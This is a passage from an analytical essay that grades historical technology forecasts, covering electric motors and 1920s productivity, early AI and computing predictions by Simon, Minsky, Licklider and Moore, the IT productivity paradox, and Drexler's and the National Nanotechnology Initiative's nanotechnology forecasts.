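The main benefit of electric motors was not the one their sellers had promised. An engineer at one manufacturer recalled that his company had won customers by offering to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60 percent, and that the customers then found other savings nobody had promised. A grader who checked only the coal bills would have called the motors a modest success and missed most of their value.

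David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, or 76 percent over the decade, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David's original paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), linked about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motor capacity.

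This was about as fast as electricity ever changed a large part of the economy, so it is a useful comparison for "a century in a decade". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a baseline of 1.25 percent a year. Measured against that baseline, manufacturing made about 45 years' worth of progress in those ten years, and the whole private economy, where TFP rose by 22 percent, made about 16 years' worth. Progress was 4.6 times as fast as the baseline in manufacturing and 1.6 times as fast in the private economy, though electricity did not cause all of either speed-up.

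David later qualified the story. He and Wright call a purely technological explanation "inadequate", because labour also became much more expensive. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers had to get more from each worker, and a strong investment climate helped them pay for new plants. The economist Alexander Field has argued that technology advanced faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, and across more of the economy, which makes the 1920s look less exceptional.

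The evidence for the delay itself is stronger. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, found long lags after steam power and computing as well as electricity. But forty years is not a general rule, because part of electricity's delay came from durable old factories and the slow growth of utilities. A technology without such obstacles could raise productivity sooner.

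### One prediction, three scoring dates

Dunn gave no date for "soon", so a grader has to choose one. The table below shows how his prediction scores after 10, 30 and 50 years. Dunn said nothing about productivity, so the last column shows scores for an imaginary colleague who promised in 1904 that electric motors would make factories much more productive.

| Year of grading | Factory power from motors | Usual arrangement | Dunn's grade for adoption | His colleague's grade for measured effect |
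|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 39 percent | One motor for a group of machines | No | No |
| 1934 | Between 82 percent (1929) and 90 percent (1939) | One motor per machine | Yes | Yes |
| 1954 | 85 percent | One motor per machine | Yes | Yes |

A fair grader would have marked both men wrong in 1914 and right in 1934. In 1914 the colleague would have looked especially foolish, since factories had been buying motors for 30 years with little effect on productivity. The adoption grade for 1934 is slightly uncertain because nobody collected full figures on how factories connected their motors. Devine infers the spread of unit drive from trade debates, machine tool design and the growth of utilities. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and one Maine shoe factory kept its shafts until 1962.

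Dunn would still have deserved some credit in 1914 because his prediction was closer than his rivals'. Most engineers in the 1890s had advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines, and by 1904 most observers expected them to take over eventually, but only on large tools.

Allowing more time does not make every prediction come true. The household price of electricity, in 2005 cents, was 12.8 ten years after Strauss's speech, 12.0 after 30 years and 9.3 after 50. His prediction gets a "no" on all three dates. The trend looked most favourable in 1970, when the price had fallen by 36 percent in a decade, and a grader that year could have called him early instead of wrong. The real price is now about a third higher than in 1970.

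## Grading the predictions about computing

Dunn predicted a motor for every machine "soon", so the grader had to choose a date. The first computer scientists often gave dates for their predictions, and some lived long enough to grade their own.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers what computers would do within ten years. He and Allen Newell had recently helped write one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk, which made four predictions:

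1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

The chess prediction is the easiest to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that ended on 11 May 1997, 39.5 years after the talk. Simon had allowed ten years, so the lateness factor is 3.95. Three years before the match, in *OMNI Interview* (Stewart, 1994), he said he was off "by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years, which meant 1997. He explained that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess that never came.

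A grader could still dispute the date. Crocker (1997) objected a few months after the match that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds for the title. A grader who finds this convincing could instead use 2006, when the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik, which gives a factor of 4.9. Read literally, the prediction is untested, because Simon made an exception in case the rules barred computers from the championship, and they do.

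Sceptics could be just as wrong about chess. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, the chess player David Levy wrote in the 1970s that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book", but by 1979 he had changed his mind.

Simon also claimed in 1994 that his theorem prediction had come true on time, but he had changed its wording. He recalled predicting only that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", not that it would discover the theorem or that the theorem would be new. The best early candidate under the original wording came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s. That gives a lateness factor of 3.9. But few people outside algebra had heard of the problem, and in 2020 a grader could fairly have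 said that no computer had yet proved anything important.

That view no longer holds. By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November. Even a grader who accepts nothing earlier has to mark the prediction true, with a factor of 6.9. The remaining objection is that Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, so no computer "discovered" it. This seems too strict, since mathematicians give most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proves it.

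The music prediction had arguably come true before Simon made it. He mentioned in the talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results "aesthetically interesting". In 1994 he cited music from the same university as proof he was right. He had played recordings to several professional musicians without identifying the music, and they found it interesting. Hiding the composer was sensible, but Simon chose the judges, and "interesting" is a lower standard than the "considerable aesthetic value" he had predicted.

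Simon admitted that people could "quibble about the word most" in the prediction about psychology. Psychologists came to describe thinking as information processing, but they wrote only a minority of their theories as programs.

Simon thus counted three of his four predictions as fulfilled on time, while a strict grader in 1967 would have counted none. He still defended them in a 1998 email, published as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

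### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to his 1965 book on automation, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to a 1960 essay in a separate review of early AI forecasts, so the deadline was 1980 rather than 1985.

Simon seems to have meant human-level AI. Muehlhauser doubts this because the same passage lists jobs that people would keep, but Simon based that list on comparative advantage, the principle that workers should do whatever they are relatively best at. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his example, in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers. Employers would then use computers for the books and hire more stenographers, even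 though computers are better at both jobs. So people could keep their jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. Elsewhere in the essay, Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

This forecast of capability was badly wrong in 1980, and until recently "no" looked likely to remain the correct grade for decades. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent. The grade is now "partly", at least for work done on a computer. "Any work" also includes plumbing and nursing, so the full prediction remains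 unfulfilled and its lateness factor is at least 3.3 and rising.

Simon was more accurate about which abilities would come last. He wrote that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than the brain, and robots still lag behind AI that works with text and code. Langlois thinks the essay's predictions about jobs hold up remarkably well. Simon expected people to move from assembly work and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service, which is roughly what happened as the service economy grew. His prediction that managers would be needed less as supervisors is harder to check.

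Simon's 1957 talk also made an even broader claim, that in a "visible future" computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged that AI was still "a considerable distance" from this. Six years later, AI attempts nearly every kind of problem that people solve by thinking, though not always well. Because Simon set no deadline, the prediction's grade can rise as AI improves but can't fall because of delay.

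### What Minsky said, and what he may not have said

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997, when computers could play chess but could not hold a conversation. At the end of 2026, the first claim looks true, though it took about twice as long as Minsky predicted. Whether the problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" is still a matter of opinion.

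Minsky may not have made his most famous prediction. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quotes him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Muehlhauser collected reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Even so, Armstrong and Sotala cite the quotation as an example of people who thought AI was imminent.

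Minsky sometimes exaggerated in conversation. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that an associate advised in 1993 against using an outrageous remark unless Minsky had said it three times. A grader should leave the *Life* quotation out of Minsky's record and use the 1967 statement, which he published himself.

Other experts were more cautious than Simon and Minsky, so those two men's predictions don't represent the whole field. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read print faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The 50 years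 ended in 2022, so only the last group, which was also the largest, was not clearly too optimistic.

### Forecasts by engineers

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners long before machines could think alone. He had a little evidence from 1957, when he recorded how he spent his own working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs, much of which computers could do.

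Licklider guessed that the partnership between people and computers would last 15 years, but he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", so nobody can score the guess. Two of his other forecasts had usable dates. In one, he thought it reasonable to imagine that in 10 or 15 years a network of "thinking centers" would combine libraries with shared computers. The first link of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, worked in 1969, and by 1972 subscribers could search technical literature over a telephone line. Both arrived on time, partly because Licklider ran the Pentagon office that funded much of the early work.

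He also reported that recognizing 2,000 spoken words might take "perhaps five years". IBM demonstrated a system for 5,000 words in 1984, so the lateness factor is about 5. He was too pessimistic in one case, when he said that computers would never store the full text of all scientific papers, because the memory would cost billions of dollars.

Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, made the most precise forecast of the period. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), he predicted that by 1975 the cheapest way to make electronics would be to put 65,000 components on one chip. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) puts the number in 1965 at about 60, so he was predicting ten doublings in ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extended a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964.

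In 1975 Moore found that the best memory chips had kept up with his forecast, and he slowed it to a doubling every two years. A harsher grader could use processors instead. Intel's 8080, from 1974, had roughly 5,000 transistors, or a little over six doublings, which gives a pace multiplier of about 0.6. Moore also expected home computers and "personal portable communications equipment", both of which arrived, though he gave no date for either.

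### Jobs and incomes

Some of the boldest claims came from people who did not build computers. Symmetrical Data Security (2023) reprints an article listing 1960s writers and activists, including the economist Robert Heilbroner, who wanted a guaranteed income because they feared automation would leave too little work. It also quotes Donald Michael, who wrote in 1962 that in twenty years most citizens would be "unable to understand the cybernated world", and that a small, almost separate society would be in rapport with the computers.

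By 1982, the number of employed Americans had risen from about 67 million to nearly 100 million, and families were buying home computers. Michael's description of baffled citizens is hard to test, but the predicted job shortage did not happen.

Simon disagreed with the pessimists about jobs, but he was too optimistic about incomes. He expected average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review in which Heilbroner scoffed at this because people would surely run out of things to want. In 2005 the average was about $12,000 to $14,000 in 1966 dollars, depending on the price index. Heilbroner was right to doubt the figure, but for the wrong reason. Incomes fell short mainly because productivity grew more slowly than Simon had assumed.

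### The scorecard

The grades below are as of December 2026.

| Prediction | Capability | Adoption | Measured effect | Social consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion by 1967 | Yes | – | – | – | Lateness factor 3.95 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: new theorem by 1967 | Yes | – | – | – | Factor 3.9 to 6.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value by 1967 | Partly | – | – | – | No agreed date |
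| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology as programs by 1967 | – | Partly | – | – | Factor at least 6.9 |
| Simon, 1960: machines capable of any work by 1980 | Partly | – | – | Partly | Factor at least 3.3 |
| Simon, 1960s: family income of $28,000 after 2000 | – | – | No | – | Not reached by 2005 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI within a generation | Partly | – | – | – | Factor about 2 or more |
| Licklider, 1960: networked centers by 1970–75 | Yes | – | – | – | On time |
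| Licklider, 1960: speech recognition by 1965 | Yes | – | – | – | Factor about 5 |
| Moore, 1965: 65,000 components by 1975 | Yes | – | – | – | On time for memory chips |
| Guaranteed-income advocates, 1960s: too few jobs | – | – | – | No | No deadline |

Moore did much better than Simon and Minsky, but not every narrow prediction succeeded. The predictions about chess and speech recognition were narrow too, and both achievements took four or five times as long as predicted. Moore had the advantage of extending a measured trend in a quantity his own industry controlled. Simon was extrapolating from a handful of programs that each did something different, and he told his audience that successful examples were "still very few". A champion chess program needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1957, and nobody knew how much.

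The sweeping predictions also look better now than they did for most of their history. A grader in 2015 would readily have marked Minsky's prediction wrong. But anyone who spent money in 1967 preparing for thinking machines by the 1990s would still have wasted it.

### The productivity puzzle

Simon based his income forecast on growth of 3 percent a year, which was plausible because US output per hour had grown by about 2.8 percent a year from 1948 to 1973. Productivity growth then fell by almost half, just as companies were buying computers in large numbers. In a 1987 book review for the *New York Times*, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

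In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), Erik Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations for the missing productivity gains from computers into four groups. Statisticians might be missing the gains, especially in services such as banking, where output is hard to count. The gains might come late, as they had with electric motors. Companies might be using computers to take business from each other, which helps the winner but adds nothing to total output. Or managers might be wasting money on computers.

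Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered a simpler answer in 1994: there were not yet enough computers to add much to economic growth. Computing equipment made up only about 2 percent of the business capital stock. *Growth accounting*, the standard method for dividing growth among its sources, multiplies the growth of each input by its share of income. If income from computers is 1 percent of national income and the stock of computers grows by 20 percent a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

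Growth in output per hour roughly doubled after 1995. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), split it up as follows for US businesses outside farming:

| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| From using more information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
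| From making information technology more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| From everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |

Information technology directly accounts for 0.73 points of the 1.5-point acceleration, or about half. Some of the rest may be due to computers too, because growth accounting counts the gains from reorganizing a company around computers as "everything else". But better management also contributed. The McKinsey Global Institute concluded in 2001 that six industries explained nearly all of the acceleration up to 2000. One was retailing, where rivals had copied Walmart's methods as well as its computers.

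The boom supports the explanations based on delay and on the small number of computers, but it does not explain why growth then fell back to its old rate, even as smartphones spread. Some economists again argued that the statistics were missing output, because many new services were free. Chad Syverson tested this in 2017 and found that the slowdown had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion in annual output by 2015, far more than most estimates of the uncounted value of digital services.

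### Was there a computer revolution?

Output per hour grew as much in the nine years of the boom as it would have in about 17.5 years at the 1974 to 1995 pace, a speed-up ratio of 1.9. At the faster 1948 to 1973 pace, the same growth would have taken slightly less than ten years, so the speed-up almost disappears. Neither ratio is close to the 10 implied by "a century in a decade".

A grader checking the measured effect would have found no revolution in 1987, but might have thought in 2004 that one was only beginning. Information technology supplied nearly half of all growth in output per hour from 1974 to 2012. Yet output per hour grew only about 1.9 percent a year in total, well below the rate of the postwar decades, when most companies had no computer. "Computer revolution" is a fair description of where growth came from, but anyone who used the phrase to promise faster growth than before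 was right for nine years at most.

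## Grading the predictions about nanotechnology

"Nanotechnology" has meant two different things, whereas people who graded the early forecasts about computers agreed on what a computer was. Promoters made sweeping predictions about both kinds of nanotechnology. One is a plan for machines that build objects atom by atom, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized in 1986. The other is a broad field of research on very small structures, which the US government began to fund on a large scale after 2000. Promoters of this research expected it to support a trillion-dollar market by about 2015.

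### Machines that build with atoms

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in "unruly herds". Molecular technology, which he also called nanotechnology, would handle them one by one. Its central machine was the *assembler*, a tiny programmable device that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to join. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond, so the plan also required assemblers to copy themselves or to work in enormous numbers. Drexler provided the detailed engineering in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

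The promised results were as large as any in this field. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarizes them as pollution-free production of anything, "something approaching immortality" and the colonization of the solar system. In the foreword to Drexler's book, Marvin Minsky wrote that once molecular assembly began, fifty years could bring more change than everything since "near-medieval times". If that means about 500 years, he predicted a speed-up ratio of 10, the same as "a century in a decade". His claim is untested because molecular assembly of this kind has not begun.

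Drexler was right about one early step, protein design. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how natural proteins fold, and some had given up hope of designing new ones soon. He argued that design would be easier than prediction, because an engineer can choose a protein that folds predictably. In 2003 researchers at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Scientists could not reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins until 2020, when they used the AI system AlphaFold.

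### When assemblers were due

Readers disagree about the deadline in *Engines of Creation*. The blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) gives it as 30 years, or 2016, which makes the prediction ten years overdue. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it was new, took the estimate to be under fifty years, which gives the prediction until 2036, almost ten years from now.

Drexler gave a clearer date at a US Senate hearing in 1992, when Al Gore asked him what to expect if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of support that biotechnology had. Drexler said he could calculate how molecular machines behave but not how fast a research programme would go. He then gave his usual answer, that large-scale applications in 15 years would not be surprising. Molecular manufacturing never got that support, so he could fairly say the condition was not met.

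In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, he gave two "conservative" estimates for the arrival of assemblers. He advised anyone counting on the benefits to plan on 20 years, and anyone worried about a competitor getting there first to plan on 10. The first estimate is meant to err late and the second early, so neither is an ordinary forecast, but together they suggest that he expected assemblers between 2004 and 2014.

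His 1993 prediction for *Wired* magazine, which Elon University keeps in a database, is easier to check. He expected molecular-sized devices around 2015, with which "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". The fastest computer of mid-1993 ran at about 60 billion calculations a second. A million of them would have been nearly twice as fast as the best supercomputer of 2015, while a good phone that year was only as fast as a handful of them.

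A reader's comment under *How and why to read Drexler on AI* describes Drexler's boldest dated forecasts, made in 1995. He expected complete assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. The commenter, who was arguing against trusting Drexler on AI, says Drexler ranked last of seven futurists whose predictions were graded. *A double feature on the Extropians* identifies the seven as members of an online group of techno-optimists, so Drexler was being compared with other optimists.

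Others later made similar forecasts. According to *The slow road to digital matter*, Ray Kurzweil expected in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025. In 2013 the science historian James Burke expected kits for a home "nano-fabricator" in 2040.

| Forecast | Due | Lateness factor in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992: large-scale applications | 2007 | At least 2.3, if one ignores the condition |
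| Drexler, 1993: a million supercomputers in a pocket | About 2015 | At least 1.5 |
| Drexler, 1994: assemblers | 2004 to 2014 | At least 1.6 |
| Drexler, 1995: complete assemblers | 2026 | At least 1 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | At least 1.05 |
| Burke, 2013: home fabricator kits | 2040 | Not due |

The Foresight Institute itself has wondered whether the technology always seems about 20 years away. The newer forecasts look better than the old ones when scored by lateness factor, but only because less time has passed since they were made.

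### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

A machine that is late may also be impossible. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped molecules of carbon), thought that assemblers were. He was an enthusiast for nanotechnology in general, and had entered the field after reading Drexler's book. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he made two objections:

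- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction involves many atoms in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. An assembler would need a finger to control each one, but its fingers would also consist of atoms, and they would not all fit.
- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms would bond to the fingers, which could then not let go of them in the right place.

The Foresight Nanotech Institute quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

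Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would position whole reactive molecules, in which each atom's bonds to its neighbours are enough to hold it. Enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in living cells that build proteins) also do precise chemistry without fingers.

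Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to raise a new objection. He wrote that the enzymes he knew of work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked Drexler to explain any method he had for doing enzyme-like chemistry without water.

Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes. In a desktop "nanofactory", conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without any liquid. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions, and each step could happen about a million times a second. Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would get a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that work reliably would be "very, very short".

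Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because he had been proposing to position molecules since 1981. The Foresight Nanotech Institute presented Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession, but Smalley had conceded only that water-based tools could do precise chemistry. The New Atlantis wrote that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but the burden of proof was on Drexler, since nobody had built the machine. Neither man had much experimental evidence on the most important question, which was how many useful reactions a mechanical arm could carry out.

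The two positions also differ for a grader, because one working assembler would prove Smalley wrong, but no number of failed attempts would prove Drexler's machine impossible.

### The 2006 review

In December 2003 Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study whether *molecular self-assembly* could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules drift into place and stick together, as they do when a virus forms. The council's report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found the method feasible for materials and simple devices but limited for complicated products, because simple self-assembly does not correct errors. If one part in a thousand goes wrong, 37 percent of products with 1,000 parts come out perfect, but only about one in 22,000 products with 10,000 parts do.

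The committee then considered manufacturing systems like Drexler's, which Congress had not asked about. It found that the theory behind them used accepted science, but that experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. The speed, error rates and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets in space, published 54 years before the first satellite flew, and with modern studies of space elevators, which no one has built.

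The finding supports neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor Drexler's predicted dates. There was already some evidence that position can control a reaction. In 2000 a team used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and in 2004 researchers in Australia placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow and difficult and covered very few kinds of reaction.

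### The trillion-dollar market

The second group of predictions came from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US research programme that President Clinton announced in January 2000. He gave three examples of what it might achieve: a material ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and a way to detect tumours only a few cells in size. He added that some goals might take 20 years or more.

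Twenty-six years later, the results are mixed. Six 2-terabyte memory cards fit in a cubic centimetre, which is enough for the text of the library's books, usually estimated at 10 terabytes, but not for its pictures and recordings. No routine test detects a tumour of only a few cells. Whether the strength goal has been met depends on which steel is used for comparison, since some carbon fibres were already ten times as strong as ordinary steel before Clinton spoke.

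The most repeated forecast is associated with Mihail Roco, who led the initiative's planning at the National Science Foundation (NSF). A report he edited with William Bainbridge in 2001 put the market at $1 trillion a year by 2015. One version of the forecast covers products in which nanotechnology will "play a key role". Roco's *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* covers products "affected by nanotechnology" in 10 to 15 years, a much looser criterion. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler remembered the deadline as ten years.

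The forecast of 2 million nanotechnology workers that often accompanied the $1 trillion forecast was derived from it, by dividing the $1 trillion by an assumed output of $500,000 per worker. A further forecast of 7 million jobs adds 2.5 related jobs for each of those workers. Grading all three separately would count the same estimate three times.

Whether the trillion arrived depends on what one adds up. Suppose a $30,000 car has a $200 fuel line that contains $10 worth of carbon nanotubes. The car adds $10 to the market for nanomaterials, $200 to the market for components and $30,000 to the market for products that contain nanotechnology. Published figures differ in the same way:

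| What the figure counts | Source | Amount | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | BCC Research, forecast for 2015 | $19 billion | 2 percent |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices | BCC Research, forecast for 2015 | $26 billion | 3 percent |
| Whole products | Roco, for 2009 | About $250 billion | 25 percent |
| Whole products | Lux Research, for 2014 | Over $1 trillion | Over 100 percent |

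The first two rows come from a report by the market research firm BCC Research, which Nanowerk (2010), a nanotechnology news site, called more honest than the usual forecasts. Both are forecasts made five years ahead, but even if the true figures were twice as high, they would be far below a trillion. The third row is from Roco's *The long view of nanotechnology development* (2011). The last is from Lux Research, another market research firm, whose work the NSF helped to fund.

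By the widest count, the forecast was almost exactly on schedule, with a pace multiplier of 1. Roco (2012), in *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, put the market at about $30 billion in 2000. Reaching $1 trillion in 15 years takes growth of 26 percent a year, which would have produced about $245 billion by 2009, and Roco reported about $250 billion. Roco also made the forecast, so this result is weaker evidence than an independent count would be.

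Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* objects that trillion-dollar forecasts rest on a "highly inflationary" method. The highest forecast at the time was $2.95 trillion by 2015. That was more than a hundred times BCC's figure for the same year, a gap too large to resolve with better sales data.

Roco was forecasting sales of products rather than powders, so the narrow counts don't fit his prediction. The car doesn't fit either, because he specified a "key role" for nanotechnology and the car would sell just as well with an ordinary fuel line. A fair test would count a product at full price only if it could not do its job without the nanotechnology.

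Computer chips pass that test, but most of their sales would have happened without the initiative. The initiative defined nanotechnology as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and by the time of the 2006 review, the newest chip factories were making wires 90 nanometres wide. A huge existing industry had therefore come under the definition by continuing its usual work. Chip sales came to about $335 billion in 2015, a third of the predicted trillion. The fairest grade for the forecast is "partly", because the sales existed on a wide count, but that count includes products that barely needed nanotechnology or were coming anyway.

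### What exists in 2026

Researchers can fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres across by mixing it with a few hundred short strands that pin it together. They use such shapes to hold other molecules in precise positions. This is the current technology closest to Drexler's first stage, since in 2003 he recommended starting with self-assembly. But the strands assemble themselves in water without a machine positioning each one, and they cannot build a spacecraft or another factory.

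Lipid nanoparticles, the tiny balls of fat that carry the genetic material in the mRNA vaccines for COVID, have reached billions of people. They also form by themselves when the ingredients mix. They only deliver a cargo to cells, whereas Drexler's machines were supposed to travel through the body and repair cells. They are a success for the initiative's kind of nanotechnology, though they came five years after the market forecast was due. The vaccines would not work without them, so a grader can count the vaccines' full price. Pfizer and Moderna sold about $55 billion of them in 2021, twice the 2015 sales that BCC had forecast for all nanomaterials, tools and devices.

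The most advanced chips have layers of silicon about 5 nanometres thick, and their narrowest wires are roughly 10 to 12 nanometres wide. The "2-nanometre" in the name of the newest manufacturing process is a brand and does not measure any part of the chip. According to the 2006 review, factories would work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the smallest dimension kept halving every five years. That pace would have given wires of 5.6 nanometres by 2026. The industry managed about three halvings instead of four, a pace multiplier of 0.75. It still carves its patterns from above with light and chemicals, which Drexler called bulk technology.

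As for building with atoms, *Engineering Wet Programmable Nanosystems* (2026) reports that researchers have shown in principle that mechanical positioning can drive chemical reactions, but that nobody has made the machines. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) describes a new way to place carbon atoms very precisely, but still calls Drexler's vision "far from reality". The experiments count against the strongest form of Smalley's objection, but they have not shown that his list of workable reactions is long.

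### The scorecard

These are the grades as of December 2026:

| Prediction | Capability | Adoption | Measured effect | Social consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986: assemblers that transform medicine and wealth | No | No | – | No | 2016 or 2036, depending on the reader |
| Minsky, 1986: 500 years of change in 50, once building with atoms begins | Untested | – | – | Untested | Has not started |
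| Drexler, 1993: molecular-sized devices and a million supercomputers in a pocket | Partly | – | No | – | Factor at least 1.5 |
| Clinton, 2000: strong materials, tiny libraries, early detection of tumours | Partly | – | – | – | "20 or more years" |
| Roco and Bainbridge, 2001: a $1 trillion market by 2015 | – | Partly | Partly | – | On time by the widest count |

The initiative scores better than Drexler largely because less had to happen for its main forecast to come true. Sales could reach a trillion dollars without anyone living longer, and the forecast did not specify which products to expect.

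### Claims without a deadline

Drexler's main claim in 1986 was that assemblers are possible and would change everything. An undated claim like this can never fail. A grader can instead record "not by December 2026" and grade the claim again later. A grader can also use the speaker's dated statements from other years, as in the table of deadlines above, while making clear that the dates come from those statements.

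The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third way in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, technology had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology, with one to three centuries still to go. At a steady pace, though, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years. If the original forecast was 30 years, the work should have been 90 percent complete by then, so the pace multiplier was between 0.11 and 0.33. The percentages are one person's guess, and the remaining work may be much harder or easier than the work already done. But asking several specialists to make the same estimate every ten years would at least show whether the goal was getting closer.

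Hanson also pointed out that Drexler's calculations are consistent with technology growing at its ordinary rate for another few centuries. The calculations describe where technology could end up, so someone can accept them all without expecting anything unusual soon.

The absence of assemblers after forty years is much stronger evidence against the claim that they were coming soon than against the claim that they are possible. A reader in 1986 might have thought there was an even chance that assemblers were feasible. If they were, the reader expected an average wait of 20 years, with the same chance of arrival in any year. After forty years without an assembler, that reader should put the chance that they are feasible at about 12 percent. A reader who started with the same even odds but expected an average wait of 100 years should still put it at about 40 percent.

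Supporters can explain the delay without giving up the forecast. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* argues that the vision depended on a government capable of something like the Manhattan Project, and that the United States no longer had one by 1986. Companies had little reason to do the research themselves, because it would take decades and competitors could copy the results. This may be right, but predicting when a technology will arrive includes predicting whether anyone will fund it.

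### When a field changes its name

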